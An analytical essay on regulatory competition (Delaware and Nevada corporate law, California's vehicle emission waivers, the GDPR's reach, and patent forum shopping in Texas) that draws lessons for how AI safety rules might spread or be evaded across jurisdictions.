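Defenders of competition have mostly relied on different evidence, comparing the value of Delaware companies with that of others. The best-known study, by Robert Daines (2001), used Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A high figure means investors think the company is worth more than the things it owns. After adjusting for size, type of business and other factors, Daines found that Delaware companies had a higher Tobin's Q between 1981 and 1996, by about 5% on average.

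In a 2002 working paper, Subramanian repeated the analysis with different methods. He found a premium of 2% to 3% from 1991 to 1996 and none in any year from 1997 to 2001. Bebchuk and colleagues add that Daines's figures vary too much from year to year for the law to be the cause. The premium was 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992, although Delaware law did not change dramatically in those years.

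The premium still appears in some later work. Using data from 1994 to 2013, Eldar's *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* finds a higher Tobin's Q among both large and small Delaware companies, and cites two other studies with similar results. Whether a Delaware charter is linked to a high valuation therefore seems to depend on the period and the method.

Other researchers have used event studies, which measure how far a share price departs from its expected path when news arrives. Eight such studies looked at companies that moved their incorporation to another state, nearly always Delaware. Bebchuk and colleagues set aside the two earliest as unreliable. In the other six, the average effect on share price ranged from a gain of 4.18% in a sample of 150 companies to a loss of 0.15% in the largest sample, of 294. Bebchuk and colleagues consider a gain of about 1% a fair summary,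 which is roughly the gain other research found when companies merely let shareholders vote in secret.

Neither kind of study shows that Delaware law caused the difference, because companies do not choose where to incorporate at random. If a Delaware charter raised every company's value by 5%, it would be strange for so many to incorporate elsewhere. The companies that chose Delaware must have differed in some way, perhaps by having more ambitious managers or better-connected lawyers, and that difference could explain their higher value. Bebchuk and Cohen found that the usual financial data accounted for only 13% of the variation in whether companies chose Delaware.

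Companies often change their state of incorporation while doing other things that can affect their share price. In Romano's 1985 sample of 150 moves, 63 came with a programme of buying other companies, and share prices tend to rise on news of such programmes. Managers may also wait for a good year before asking shareholders to approve a move.

Bebchuk and colleagues' most important objection would hold even if Delaware law did raise the value of companies. Suppose competition has pushed every state to favour managers. Delaware could still be the best state for shareholders because it has experienced judges and a large body of past decisions. A company would then gain by moving there, although all shareholders would be better off if states had never competed. British takeover rules, for instance, bar managers from fighting a serious bid without shareholders' approval, and no American state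 offered such a rule. Judging the competition would require comparing American law as it is with the law the country would have had without competition, and no study of Delaware's premium attempts this.

### What lax law did to Nevada's companies

Nevada provides a more direct test, because its law is openly more lenient than Delaware's. Directors and senior managers owe shareholders a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. Delaware does not let companies exempt them from damages for breaching this duty. Nevada law exempts them from damages for most breaches that do not involve intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

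Barzuza's *Nevada v. Delaware* gives an extreme example of the protection Nevada law offers. Two executives spent ten years signing each other's pay contracts and raised their combined stake in the company from 5% to 50%. The court dismissed the shareholders' claim because they had not set out specific facts showing intentional wrongdoing. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, says critics exaggerate, since most self-dealing is intentional and the law does not excuse it. Barzuza responds that Aguilar's own office advertises the protection to directors on its website.

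*What Happens in Nevada?* (Barzuza and Smith, 2014) found that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. The gap remained when Barzuza and Smith counted only serious cases, such as those that led to an investigation. Lax law could attract careless companies or make companies careless. They found some evidence of both, though less for the second, and no clear effect on the companies' value.

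Eldar argues that lax law may suit the companies that choose it. His sample contains 9,917 companies, 697 of them chartered in Nevada. The median Nevada company had $17 million in assets, compared with $212 million for the median Delaware company. For a company that small, the cost of a lawsuit may exceed whatever shareholders gain from being able to sue.

When Eldar matched companies with similar ones elsewhere, Nevada law appeared to have no effect or a negative one on the average American company, but a positive effect on the companies that had chosen it. He also found no drop in share prices when Nevada broadened its protection for managers in 2001. This is limited evidence that the change did no harm, because about two-thirds of the companies he examined already had the same protection in their charters. Eldar accepts that selection could affect the matching results, since companies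 that look similar may differ in ways that are missing from the data.

*What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2025) avoids part of this problem by following the same companies through a change in the law. In 2017 Nevada confirmed that directors need not put shareholders first and discouraged its courts from borrowing stricter rules from Delaware. Bennett and colleagues compared 151 Nevada companies with 3,041 others in the two years before the change and the two years after, leaving out companies that moved into or out of Nevada during that time. The Nevada companies' value, measured by Tobin's Q, fell 4.2% relative to the others. Board independence and attendance declined, and chief executives' excess pay rose.

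The loss was about twice as large for big companies, which fits Eldar's view that lax law does less harm to small ones. But small companies also lost value, which is harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Both studies may be right, since the 2001 law changed little for most companies, while the 2017 law removed a protection that shareholders still had.

The results for 2017 are the strongest evidence that a lax state's law can harm the shareholders it covers, but they come from a single state, so anything else that affected Nevada companies in those years could account for part of the loss. To reduce this risk, Bennett and colleagues repeat the analysis without gambling companies and without companies based in their state of incorporation, and they still find the loss.

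### Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

Until recently, clear cases of states lowering shareholder protection in response to one another were hard to find. That changed after January 2024, when a Delaware court struck down Tesla's $56 billion pay package for its chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk told companies never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. By the time Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025, three states had changed their laws.

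Delaware acted first, introducing SB 21 in February 2025 and enacting it in March. The law deals mainly with transactions between a company and a controlling shareholder, someone with enough votes to dominate the company. Previously, courts reviewed such a deal strictly unless both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved it. Under SB 21, one of those approvals is enough for most deals. The law also sets a minimum of a third of the votes for counting as a controlling shareholder, and it narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records.

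Texas followed in May with SB 29, which lets companies opt in to liability protection taken from Nevada's law, according to Barzuza. In the same month Nevada enacted AB 239, which extended its own protection, previously limited to directors and managers, to controlling shareholders. A controlling shareholder in Nevada now has only the duty not to pressure a director into serious misconduct over a deal that benefits the shareholder. Barzuza calls AB 239 a response to SB 21 and thinks Nevada has replaced Delaware as the state that others follow.

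This looks very much like a race. A lax state attracted companies, the leading state relaxed its rules, and the lax state then went further. But Delaware's reasons are open to dispute. Supporters of SB 21 said that shareholder lawsuits had become excessive and that the new rules would benefit everyone by cutting costs. If they were right, the law became less strict without becoming worse for shareholders.

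Two event studies have tested the race-to-the-bottom argument, with conflicting results. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest from other states around 18 February 2025, the first trading day after the announcement of SB 21. Delaware companies lost 1.4% of their market value relative to the others, or about $700 billion in total. The losses were larger where insiders had more power. Companies that give some shareholders extra votes did 2.3% worse than other companies, and losses grew with the size of the largest voting block. Investors had barely reacted a few months earlier when Delaware's supreme court confirmed the old, stricter rule.

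CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* presents a study by two economists at a consulting firm, who found no discernible effect. They compared companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from the bill's introduction to its signing. Ordinary price movements over those five weeks could easily hide a 1.4% loss, and the economists, who call their analysis simple, did not adjust for company size or industry. However, they also found no discernible effect when they examined individual dates and companies with extra-vote shares.

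Khoo and Tallarita's study deserves more weight because it covers more companies and adjusts for differences between them. It also found that losses rose with insiders' power, as one would expect if the law caused them. The 1.4% figure is less certain because other news that week may have affected Delaware companies differently. SB 21 probably cost some shareholders money, mainly in companies with a powerful insider.

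Figures on where companies incorporate are mixed on what Delaware got in return. *DExit Trends* (Jetley and Mulford, 2026) reports that 33 public companies worth at least $250 million left Delaware between January 2024 and July 2026, while five moved there. Twelve of the departures came in the first half of 2026, after SB 21 had been in force for most of a year. This is still a small movement, since about 3,600 listed companies of that size are based in the United States.

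Delaware's share of newly listed companies rose from 77% in 2025 to 87% in the first half of 2026. Its share by value was only 7%, almost entirely because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, listed with a Texas charter at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

The pattern fits the founder example fairly well. Most companies still choose the stricter state when they first sell shares, which is when buyers can offer a lower price if the law is bad. Of the twelve companies that left in the first half of 2026, six had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes. Two of those six moved by written consent, without a vote at a shareholder meeting.

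Ordinary shareholders can sometimes block a move, though. In June 2026 a plan to move Archer Aviation from Delaware to Texas failed, with only 31% in favour. Exxon Mobil, whose largest shareholder has 9% of the votes, won 71% support for its move from New Jersey to Texas. Some investors evidently do not regard Texas law as a threat.

Barzuza suggests two remedies. Congress could make Delaware's main duties a minimum for every state, so that states could not compete by going below them. A company with a dominant shareholder could also be required to get approval from a majority of the other shareholders before it reincorporates in another state. The race argument depends on those shareholders having no veto, and this rule would restore it, but it would not help them if the state where their company is already incorporated relaxed its law.

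### What carries over to AI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, illustrates the limits of this evidence. Its Texas charter determines which law applies if shareholders accuse Musk of enriching himself. But the charter does not affect what xAI must do before offering its models in Europe, because the EU's AI Act covers models placed on the EU market wherever the supplier is incorporated. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers do not depend on the state of incorporation either.

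The company law that applies to a firm depends on where it is incorporated, which it can change by filing papers in another state. Most AI rules apply based on where a developer's customers are, so escaping one usually means giving up a market, which costs far more. The premise that companies can easily choose who oversees them therefore does not hold for most AI rules. It is more plausible for rules tied to where a developer trains its models or keeps its headquarters, and for checks by private evaluators that the developer selects.

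Governments may have more to gain from AI developers than states gain from charters. Kahan and Kamar note that most states earn little from incorporations, while a single car factory can bring thousands of jobs and as much as $1 billion in investment. States offer large tax breaks to win such projects. An AI developer's headquarters or data centre is more like a car factory than a charter, so governments have a stronger motive to bid for it. But the developer has to move people and equipment to accept the offer.

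The other two premises seem more likely to hold for AI than for company law, because many of the people a model could harm have no relationship with its developer. Unlike shareholders, they cannot vote on a move or respond to it by paying less for shares.

Romano argues that states can be left to compete over company law because its costs and benefits fall on managers and shareholders, with no significant effect on outsiders. She accepts that a state will tend to get the balance wrong when it can push costs onto people elsewhere. Serious harms from AI models would often cross borders, so even someone who supports competition over company law has reason to oppose letting developers choose which safety law applies to them.

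The same difference limits what we can learn from the studies of Delaware and Nevada. Nearly all of them judge a law by its effect on the value of the companies it covers. That makes sense for a law meant to protect shareholders, but a lax AI safety rule might raise a developer's share price by saving it the cost of testing while exposing everyone else to more danger. A study that found no loss to investors would therefore not be evidence that the rule was safe.

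Nevada's 2017 law gave managers more freedom from shareholders and allowed directors to consider employees, customers and the wider community, but Bennett and colleagues found that the companies' environmental and social performance got worse. This is a reason not to assume that an AI developer will become safer once its founders answer less to investors, although the ratings covered ordinary corporate conduct and not dangerous models.

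Company law can also affect safety directly, by determining who inside a developer can stop a release. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general could have challenged OpenAI's plan because the nonprofit was chartered there, and California's could have because the nonprofit operated and held charitable assets there.

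Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. California's attorney general also got OpenAI to commit to staying in the state, which shows that an official can seek stricter safety terms while trying to keep a developer.

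OpenAI had to satisfy both officials, so it could not play one against the other, as a company choosing between Delaware and Nevada can. A safety promise that only shareholders could enforce would be much weaker, because the developer might move its charter to a state where shareholders can seldom inspect the records or get a claim to trial. Shareholders could then rarely enforce the promise, even if its wording stayed the same.

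## The argument that strict rules spread and the evidence from product standards

A carmaker that wants Californian customers has to meet California's emission limits, whereas a company can choose which state charters it. People who expect strict rules to spread start from this difference. The political scientist David Vogel called this spread the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. Anu Bradford, a law professor, described the European Union's version as the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. In both cases the strict government regulates only its own market. Whether its rules spread further depends on firms and other governments, which have different reasons for adopting them.

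### Spread by cost and spread by copying

Firms may apply a strict rule everywhere because separate versions would cost more, as the baker did in making all six schools' bread nut-free. The law professor Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that customers elsewhere may then get a product that their government never required and that they did not want to pay extra for.

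Governments may also copy the rule, often because firms that already have to follow it urge them to. This was the subject of Vogel's book. He described firms lobbying for rules like California's in states that did not have them. As Frankenreiter points out, Vogel did not suggest that California's rules led carmakers to change the cars they sold in those states. Later writers often used the same case to make an argument about cost. Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, for instance, wrote in 2006 that General Motors would build cars to the Californian standard for the whole country because that was cheaper than customising them.

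A firm may also extend a strict rule because its customers like it or because it wants good publicity. This is more welcome than extending a rule because of cost, since customers get something they value. Rules that spread because of cost can be bad as well as good. Frankenreiter notes in ProMarket that the mechanism that might lead Google to give Americans better privacy might also lead companies to censor speech.

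Bradford's five conditions mainly concern spread by cost:

- **Market size.** Leaving the strict market would cost firms more than complying.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The government has the expertise and legal powers to write detailed rules and punish firms that break them.
- **Stringent standards.** It chooses stricter rules than other governments do.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule applies to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
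- **Nondivisibility.** Firms cannot cheaply follow the rule in one place and ignore it in another.

Company charters do not meet the fourth condition, which helps explain why Delaware's stricter rules did not bind companies that preferred Nevada. Most of the dispute over digital products concerns the fifth condition.

### How California's car rules spread

California began statewide work on car pollution in 1957, several years before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, to spare manufacturers a patchwork of rules, but it made an exception for California. The state can enforce a stricter standard if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants it a waiver. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in a September 2026 ruling, *California v. United States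 Environmental Protection Agency*.

The EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California was arbitrary in judging its standards, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they conflict with another part of the Clean Air Act, which covers matters such as technical feasibility. The agency has granted more than 100 waivers and refused only one outright.

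The federal government and other states both copied California's vehicle rules. The first federal emission standards came largely from California's, and Congress required diagnostic devices in new cars two years after California did. From 1977, Congress also let other states adopt California's standards if their versions were identical and manufacturers had two years' notice. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California's air regulator estimated that states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles.

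Manufacturers therefore had to meet two sets of standards, instead of a possible 51. They could build "federal cars" and "California cars", in the words of an earlier court decision. Because they could build separate versions, and because much of the spread came through legislation, the most famous example of the California effect is weak evidence that strict rules spread because building one version costs less. Some manufacturers may still have preferred to build one version, but Frankenreiter found that most of the evidence usually offered for this is anecdotal.

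Some of California's newer rules could hardly have spread because of manufacturers' costs. A quota for zero-emission trucks, for example, requires a manufacturer to sell more of them in California or buy credits from a company that has done so. The manufacturer can do either without changing the trucks it sells in Texas.

### Congress cancels three waivers

In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three of California's waivers as "rules" and began sending them to Congress. The label mattered because the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law, lets Congress cancel an agency's rule by simple majority, without the 60 Senate votes that most legislation needs. Congress's auditors had concluded in 2023 that a similar waiver decision was an order, not a rule. The Senate's parliamentarian also thought that the Act did not cover waivers, according to Legal Planet's *Judge Smacks Down EPA’s Attempt to Revoke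 Six of California’s Waivers*, a commentary by law professor Ann Carlson. Congress passed the resolutions anyway, and President Trump signed them on 12 June 2025.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the waivers had allowed California to phase out sales of new petrol cars by 2035, require manufacturers to sell a rising share of zero-emission trucks, and enforce tighter limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. The nitrogen oxide limit for heavy trucks was to fall from 0.20 to 0.05 grams per unit of engine work, and then to 0.02 starting with the 2027 model year.

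Other states can copy California's standards only if those standards have a waiver, so the resolutions also threatened the other states' versions. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, and the case was still pending in September 2026. If the states lose, a future administration will find it hard to restore the waivers, because the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

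Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the strict rules, according to *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal.

### The truck makers change sides

In July 2023 California's air regulator, CARB, announced an agreement with truck makers called the Clean Truck Partnership. The signatories promised not to challenge several of the state's rules, and to follow them even if a court struck down the waivers. In return, the state gave them more time and moved its nitrogen oxide limits closer to the federal ones. One manufacturer, PACCAR, praised the "regulatory certainty" this would bring.

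In August 2025 the US Justice Department told three of the companies to stop complying. Four days later those three and PACCAR sued California to escape both the agreement and the rules. Before the ruling, California offered to approve trucks that met only the federal standards, while reserving the right to enforce its own later, but on 27 October it also sued the four companies for breach of contract. On 31 October, in *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025), Judge Dena Coggins of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California barred the state from enforcing the agreement while the case continued.

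Coggins refused to block the rules, because California's offer meant the companies faced no immediate harm from them. She treated the agreement differently, partly because it included a ban on sales of new combustion trucks from the 2036 model year, for which California had never obtained a waiver. Her order is preliminary, so it does not settle whether the agreement was lawful.

The companies' change of sides fits poorly with the theory that firms already following a strict rule will help to spread it. A firm gains from extending a rule when some of its rivals avoid the cost of complying. Transport Topics reports that the truck makers in the case accounted for 99.9% of American sales of the heaviest trucks in 2024. They had almost no unregulated rivals, so repeal would save all of them money without putting any at a disadvantage. In 2023, when the rules looked likely to survive, an agreement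 that softened them was a reasonable alternative to repeal.

### How durable the ratchet was

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009 for California's first greenhouse-gas standards and another for lawn equipment. It sent two more in July. On 2 September Howell ordered the agency to return the four waivers in the case to their status before June. She found that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully in relabelling them as rules, since it had written in each waiver that it was not a rule.

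The injunction does not revive the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025. Carlson thinks Howell's reasoning could influence the court hearing the dispute over them, but that judges may be more reluctant to overturn an act of Congress than an agency's decision. DieselNet quotes the EPA as considering an immediate appeal, so the September ruling may not last. A week after the ruling, California asked for a similar order on the two July waivers, according to Mealey's *Calif. Seeks Injunction For 2 Later-Filed EPA Reclassifications In CAA Waiver Suit* (2026).

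California's waiver system still operated for 58 years before Congress cancelled a waiver. The first Trump administration had withdrawn a waiver granted in 2013, but the Biden administration restored it in 2022. The car case supports the claim that strict rules can spread and survive for decades, but not the stronger claim that they become irreversible once enough governments have adopted them.

The number of governments that had copied California's rules was a poor guide to how secure those rules were, because every copy depended on the same federal permission and Congress could undermine them all at once. Rules that seventeen states had adopted under independent powers would have been much harder to reverse. State AI laws in the US have a similar weakness because Congress could preempt them together, but it cannot repeal the EU's AI Act.

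The timing also mattered, since the waivers Congress cancelled were all recent and their most expensive requirements still lay ahead. Industry probably has the strongest reason to fight a rule at this stage, because repeal saves manufacturers less once they have redesigned their engines. But the EPA's attempt to remove the 2009 waiver shows that an old rule can still become a target if a government or another industry objects to it. The oil industry's trade associations joined that case on the EPA's side because cleaner vehicles reduce fuel sales.

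### Privacy rules and American websites

Online services are more like AI models than cars are, and the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), let researchers see how these services respond to strict rules. When the law took effect in May 2018, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, which many commentators took as proof of the Brussels effect.

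Frankenreiter checked whether other companies did the same. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular American sites and 336 were for users in Germany or Britain. He measured how much text each policy gained and how much of its vocabulary was specific to the GDPR, and coded the policies of 246 sites by hand.

Between early April and early July 2018, the average American policy grew by 16.7%, compared with 59.6% for European ones. More than a third of the American policies gained no new text. Only 18.4% changed as much as Google's and Facebook's did.

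The two groups of sites might have differed in other ways, so Frankenreiter also compared 67 services that had separate American and European policies. For 33 of them, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy. Amazon, for instance, rewrote its European policies and left its American one unchanged.

A longer policy does not necessarily give Americans more rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but gave only European users the right to see, correct or delete their personal data. Frankenreiter concluded that most American services gave Europeans stronger protection than Americans. Facebook also made exceptions to its worldwide promise. It switched on facial recognition automatically for many Americans but required Europeans to opt in.

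The study has two main limits. It relied on companies' written policies, and a company might treat Americans better than its policy promises, although the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed this idea. It also had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected, so he had to infer the law's influence from the timing and content of the policy changes.

He also counts each website once, however many people use it. Google and Facebook were outliers among companies, but their decisions affected very many users. A few developers serve most of the AI market, so if the largest act as Google and Facebook did, a rule could reach most users even if most companies confined it to one country.

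Some changes did spread without any promise to users. Christian Peukert and colleagues found that websites also reduced their use of outside services where the GDPR did not apply. A likely explanation is that removing shared code changes the site for everyone, while a legal right can easily be limited to named countries. Frankenreiter calls their work perhaps the strongest evidence that rules spread because of cost.

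### Cookie banners in ten countries

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Global Web, Local Privacy*. In January 2025 they visited 525 globally popular sites from computers in ten countries, spending 60 seconds on each. They recorded connections to known advertising, analytics and social-media trackers, and checked screenshots for cookie banners. They compared countries using the 420 sites that loaded in all ten.

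| Where the site showed a cookie banner | Sites | Share of the 420 |
|---|---|---|
| In all ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| In exactly three countries | 40 | 10% |
| In exactly two countries | 72 | 17% |
| In no country | 97 | 23% |
| Any other number of countries | 92 | 22% |

Of the 112 sites that showed banners in two or three countries, 107 showed them in both Germany and Spain, the only EU members in the study. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect overall, but mainly a "Brussels shield" that protects people in the EU. Even the 28% may overstate the EU's influence, since the other countries' privacy laws generally require some notice too.

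A banner is also a poor measure of protection, because a company can show the same one everywhere and still track Americans more than Germans. On the same 420 sites, visitors from the two EU countries encountered an average of 4.8 trackers per site, compared with 9.7 for visitors from elsewhere.

Copying the EU's law did not guarantee the same results. Brazil modelled its privacy law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has so far focused on matters such as data breaches. More than 90% of popular Brazilian sites connected to at least one tracker, compared with 44.6% of German ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that privacy laws reduce tracking when regulators actively enforce them.

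This is plausible, but the study cannot separate enforcement from other differences between countries. The only two countries rated as having high enforcement are also the only two EU members in the study. South Korea, with medium enforcement, had about as few trackers on its local sites as Spain did. The researchers also visited the sites during a single period, so they could not observe whether tracking fell after a regulator acted.

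### Which AI rules a developer can confine to one country

The EU meets several of Bradford's conditions for AI. Its market is large, its rules are strict, and its consumers will not move abroad to escape them. Its regulatory capacity is less certain, because the AI Office is new to enforcement. Whether AI is divisible depends on what a rule requires, as three hypothetical rules show.

A country might require that, before a new model is released there, outside experts spend a month checking whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer can limit the delay to that country by releasing the model everywhere else first. The requirement then protects the country's residents poorly, because someone abroad could use the model to build a weapon that harms them.

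The test results are harder to confine to one country. If the same model runs everywhere, a dangerous ability found in one country exists in all of them, and the experts can warn other governments. But this works only if they test the underlying model. If the developer submits a version with a filter that it uses only in that country, the experts may learn little about the versions used elsewhere. A testing rule therefore has more influence abroad if it covers the model without local filters and lets the experts share their findings.

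**How a model is trained.** Another country forbids companies to offer any model trained on medical records without the patients' consent. A filter would not meet this rule, because the records have already shaped the model. The developer needs a model trained without them, and then has to decide whether to sell it everywhere.

Suppose a second training run costs $500 million, and leaving out the records would cut revenue in other countries by 2%. A developer earning $10 billion in those countries would lose $200 million, so it would sell the compliant model everywhere. A developer earning $50 billion would lose $1 billion, so it would do better to train two models. As AI companies grow, rules of this kind may become less likely to spread to other countries, unless training costs rise just as fast.

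Whether a strict rule spreads also depends on which stage of training it affects. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data, at great expense, and then adjust its behaviour with much cheaper further training. A rule that affects only the later stage may require a separate version costing a few million dollars. A country could also weaken its own rule by applying it only to training within its borders. Developers could then engage in regulatory arbitrage by training abroad and selling the same model to the country's residents.

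**What a model may say.** Suppose a third country bars chatbots from recommending election candidates. The developer can check where a user appears to be and add an instruction or filter for that country. Some residents will evade it by disguising their location, but users elsewhere need not notice any change. The rule would spread mainly if the developer trained the refusal into the model it uses in every country, perhaps because a filter proved unreliable. If the rule is a form of censorship, people elsewhere benefit because it is easy to confine to one country.

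All three cases assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download cannot control which filters people use or where they run it. It must either build the restriction into the published model or accept that people in the strict country can get an unrestricted copy.

Whether a product is divisible also depends on how a rule classifies users. Companies can usually estimate a user's location but not their nationality, which is why OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT from Italy alone while Anthropic's June shutdown affected everyone.

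### A forecast from 2022

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the AI Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that parts of the EU's rules would spread through companies' products and other governments' laws. They thought large American technology companies were especially likely to apply the rules abroad to systems that the draft classed as "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants.

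The subject of their forecast has since changed. ChatGPT appeared three months after their report, and the final Act added duties for general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original draft. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties, so the part of the forecast they were most confident in remains largely untested. Some developers have withheld products from Europe instead of applying European rules everywhere.

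The laws in California, New York and Illinois resemble the EU's rules for the most advanced models, but it is hard to tell how much the states copied from the EU. Several developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily since 2023, so the states may have drawn as much on industry practice as on the EU's rules.

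## Forum shopping among courts and regulators

Two governments with similar rules may enforce them very differently, as Brazil and Germany have with their privacy laws. Enforcement can also vary under a single law if several courts or regulators apply it and people can choose among them.

A patent holder who sues in Texas instead of California gets a different judge, jury and timetable under the same patent statute, whereas a company that moves its charter between Delaware and Nevada puts its managers under a different statute. Forum shopping among courts can therefore continue for years without anybody lowering a standard. If one restaurant inspector in ten is careless and restaurants can choose their inspector, most will choose that one, even if the other nine stay as strict as before.

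Forum shopping leads to a race to the bottom when the people running a forum want more business and have enough discretion to attract it. If ten hygiene inspection offices each earned a fee per visit and one was careless, the other nine would have a reason to become careless too. This race is harder to notice than one between legislatures, which have to vote on their concessions, because the hygiene code could stay the same.

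### How a Texas court district attracted patent cases

From 1988, a change in federal law let patent holders sue most companies in almost any federal court district where those companies sold their products. *Forum Selling* (Klerman and Reilly, 2016) describes how judges in the Eastern District of Texas used this change to attract cases, a practice Klerman and Reilly call "forum selling".

The district has no major city or technology firm, and in 2003 it was still not among the ten busiest for patent cases. It received 13% of the country's patent cases in 2007, 28% in 2014 and 44% in the first half of 2015. Part of the increase after 2011 reflects a change in how courts count cases. Until September 2011, a patent holder could sue many unrelated companies in one lawsuit, and in 2010 the district had 10% of the cases but 25% of the defendants.

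Patent holders probably valued the judges most for their reluctance to grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Defendants make most requests for summary judgment in patent cases, and patent holders win over 60% of trials, so a judge who sends more cases to trial helps patent holders even if the trials are fair.

| Patent cases | Eastern District of Texas | Comparison |
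|---|---|---|
| Cases resolved by summary judgment | 0.8% | 3.7% in all other districts |
| Defendants' success when arguing on summary judgment that a patent is invalid | 18% | 31% nationwide |
| Defendants' success when arguing on summary judgment that they did not infringe | 45% | 62% nationwide |
| Cases that go to trial | 8% | 2.8% nationwide |
| Jury trials that the patent holder wins | 72% | 61% nationwide |

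Summary judgment resolved 50 of the district's 6,421 cases between 2000 and mid-2015. At the other districts' rate, it would have resolved about 237. Early settlements could explain part of that gap, since judges don't rule on cases that settle. They explain less convincingly why so few of the requests that judges did decide succeeded. If the district attracted patent holders with weak claims, defendants should have won more of those rulings.

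Some lawyers attribute the pattern to a local belief in trial by jury. Klerman and Reilly reply that the district treated patent cases differently from others. Parties in patent cases had to ask permission, in a letter of up to five pages, before they could request summary judgment.

Patent holders could also choose their judge. Most federal courts assign cases at random, but in the Eastern District plaintiffs selected a division of the court from a drop-down menu, and the court published each judge's share of every division's cases. In 2006, choosing the Marshall division gave a 70% chance of getting Judge T. John Ward, who told a newspaper that year, "I sought out patent cases." When Ward retired in 2011, new cases shifted to another judge in Tyler, and later to Ward's successor. This suggests that patent holders cared about the judge as well as the local juries.

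Higher courts did little to stop this because they give trial judges wide discretion over procedure and usually hear appeals only after a case has ended, when many defendants have already settled. Trial judges earned no fee per case. Klerman and Reilly think prestige and a wish to help the local economy probably motivated them, so a forum may compete for cases even if nobody there is paid for it.

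Only a few judges needed to compete for patent cases. The assignment system let colleagues who disliked such cases avoid them, so they had little reason to object. A survey of all federal judges might have found almost no bias towards patent holders, even while the few judges who favoured patent holders heard a large share of patent cases.

### What happened when patent holders had less choice

In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* that a patent holder can sue an American company only in the state where it is incorporated or where it has an established place of business and has allegedly infringed the patent. Patent Progress' *Forum Selling and Judge Shopping* (2020) reports that the Eastern District's share of cases fell from more than 40% to about 10%. The ruling did not change the judges' procedures, so the fall shows how much the district's popularity had depended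 on patent holders' freedom to sue there.

Many cases then moved to the Western District of Texas. That district includes Austin, where many technology companies have offices, and a patent holder could sue those companies in the smaller city of Waco. There, Judge Alan Albright set a fast schedule that put pressure on defendants to settle. An early count by Temple Law School found that he had granted only three of 14 requests to move a case to another district. *Guest Post by Greg Reilly* reports that a fifth of American patent litigation was before him at one point. In July 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random, so filing there no longer guaranteed a particular judge.

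The Texas judges made cases harder for the companies accused of breaking the law, because the accusers chose the court. Forum shopping by a company under investigation would instead make things easier for the accused. Klerman and Reilly expect better results when both sides choose the court together. Two firms signing a contract often name the court that will hear any dispute. Because neither knows yet which of them will sue, both have reason to want a competent and neutral court. New York attracted such business by creating a commercial division with expert judges.

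Favouring plaintiffs could be an improvement if most courts were too friendly to defendants. Klerman and Reilly reject this argument for patents because most commentators thought patent law already gave patent holders too much power. Forum shopping can also harm people outside these lawsuits. *Forum Crowding* finds that in some courts crowded by forum shopping, cases subject to stricter rules on where to file may get less attention.

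### The dispute over bankruptcy courts

A large American company that goes bankrupt can usually file where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or main assets, or where an affiliate has already filed. Its managers choose the court, and its creditors are bound by that court's decisions.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in his 2005 book *Courting Failure* that competition for large cases was corrupting the bankruptcy courts, with Delaware as the leading example. He pointed out that companies reorganised there were more likely to go bankrupt again. Defenders of the Delaware court replied that a second bankruptcy is not necessarily a sign of failure, since a quick, cheap reorganisation can be worth some extra risk. Todd Zywicki, another law professor, answered LoPucki in a 2006 article. As Klerman and Reilly quote him, competition between courts can be "good or bad", depending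 on the institutions and the incentives of the people involved.

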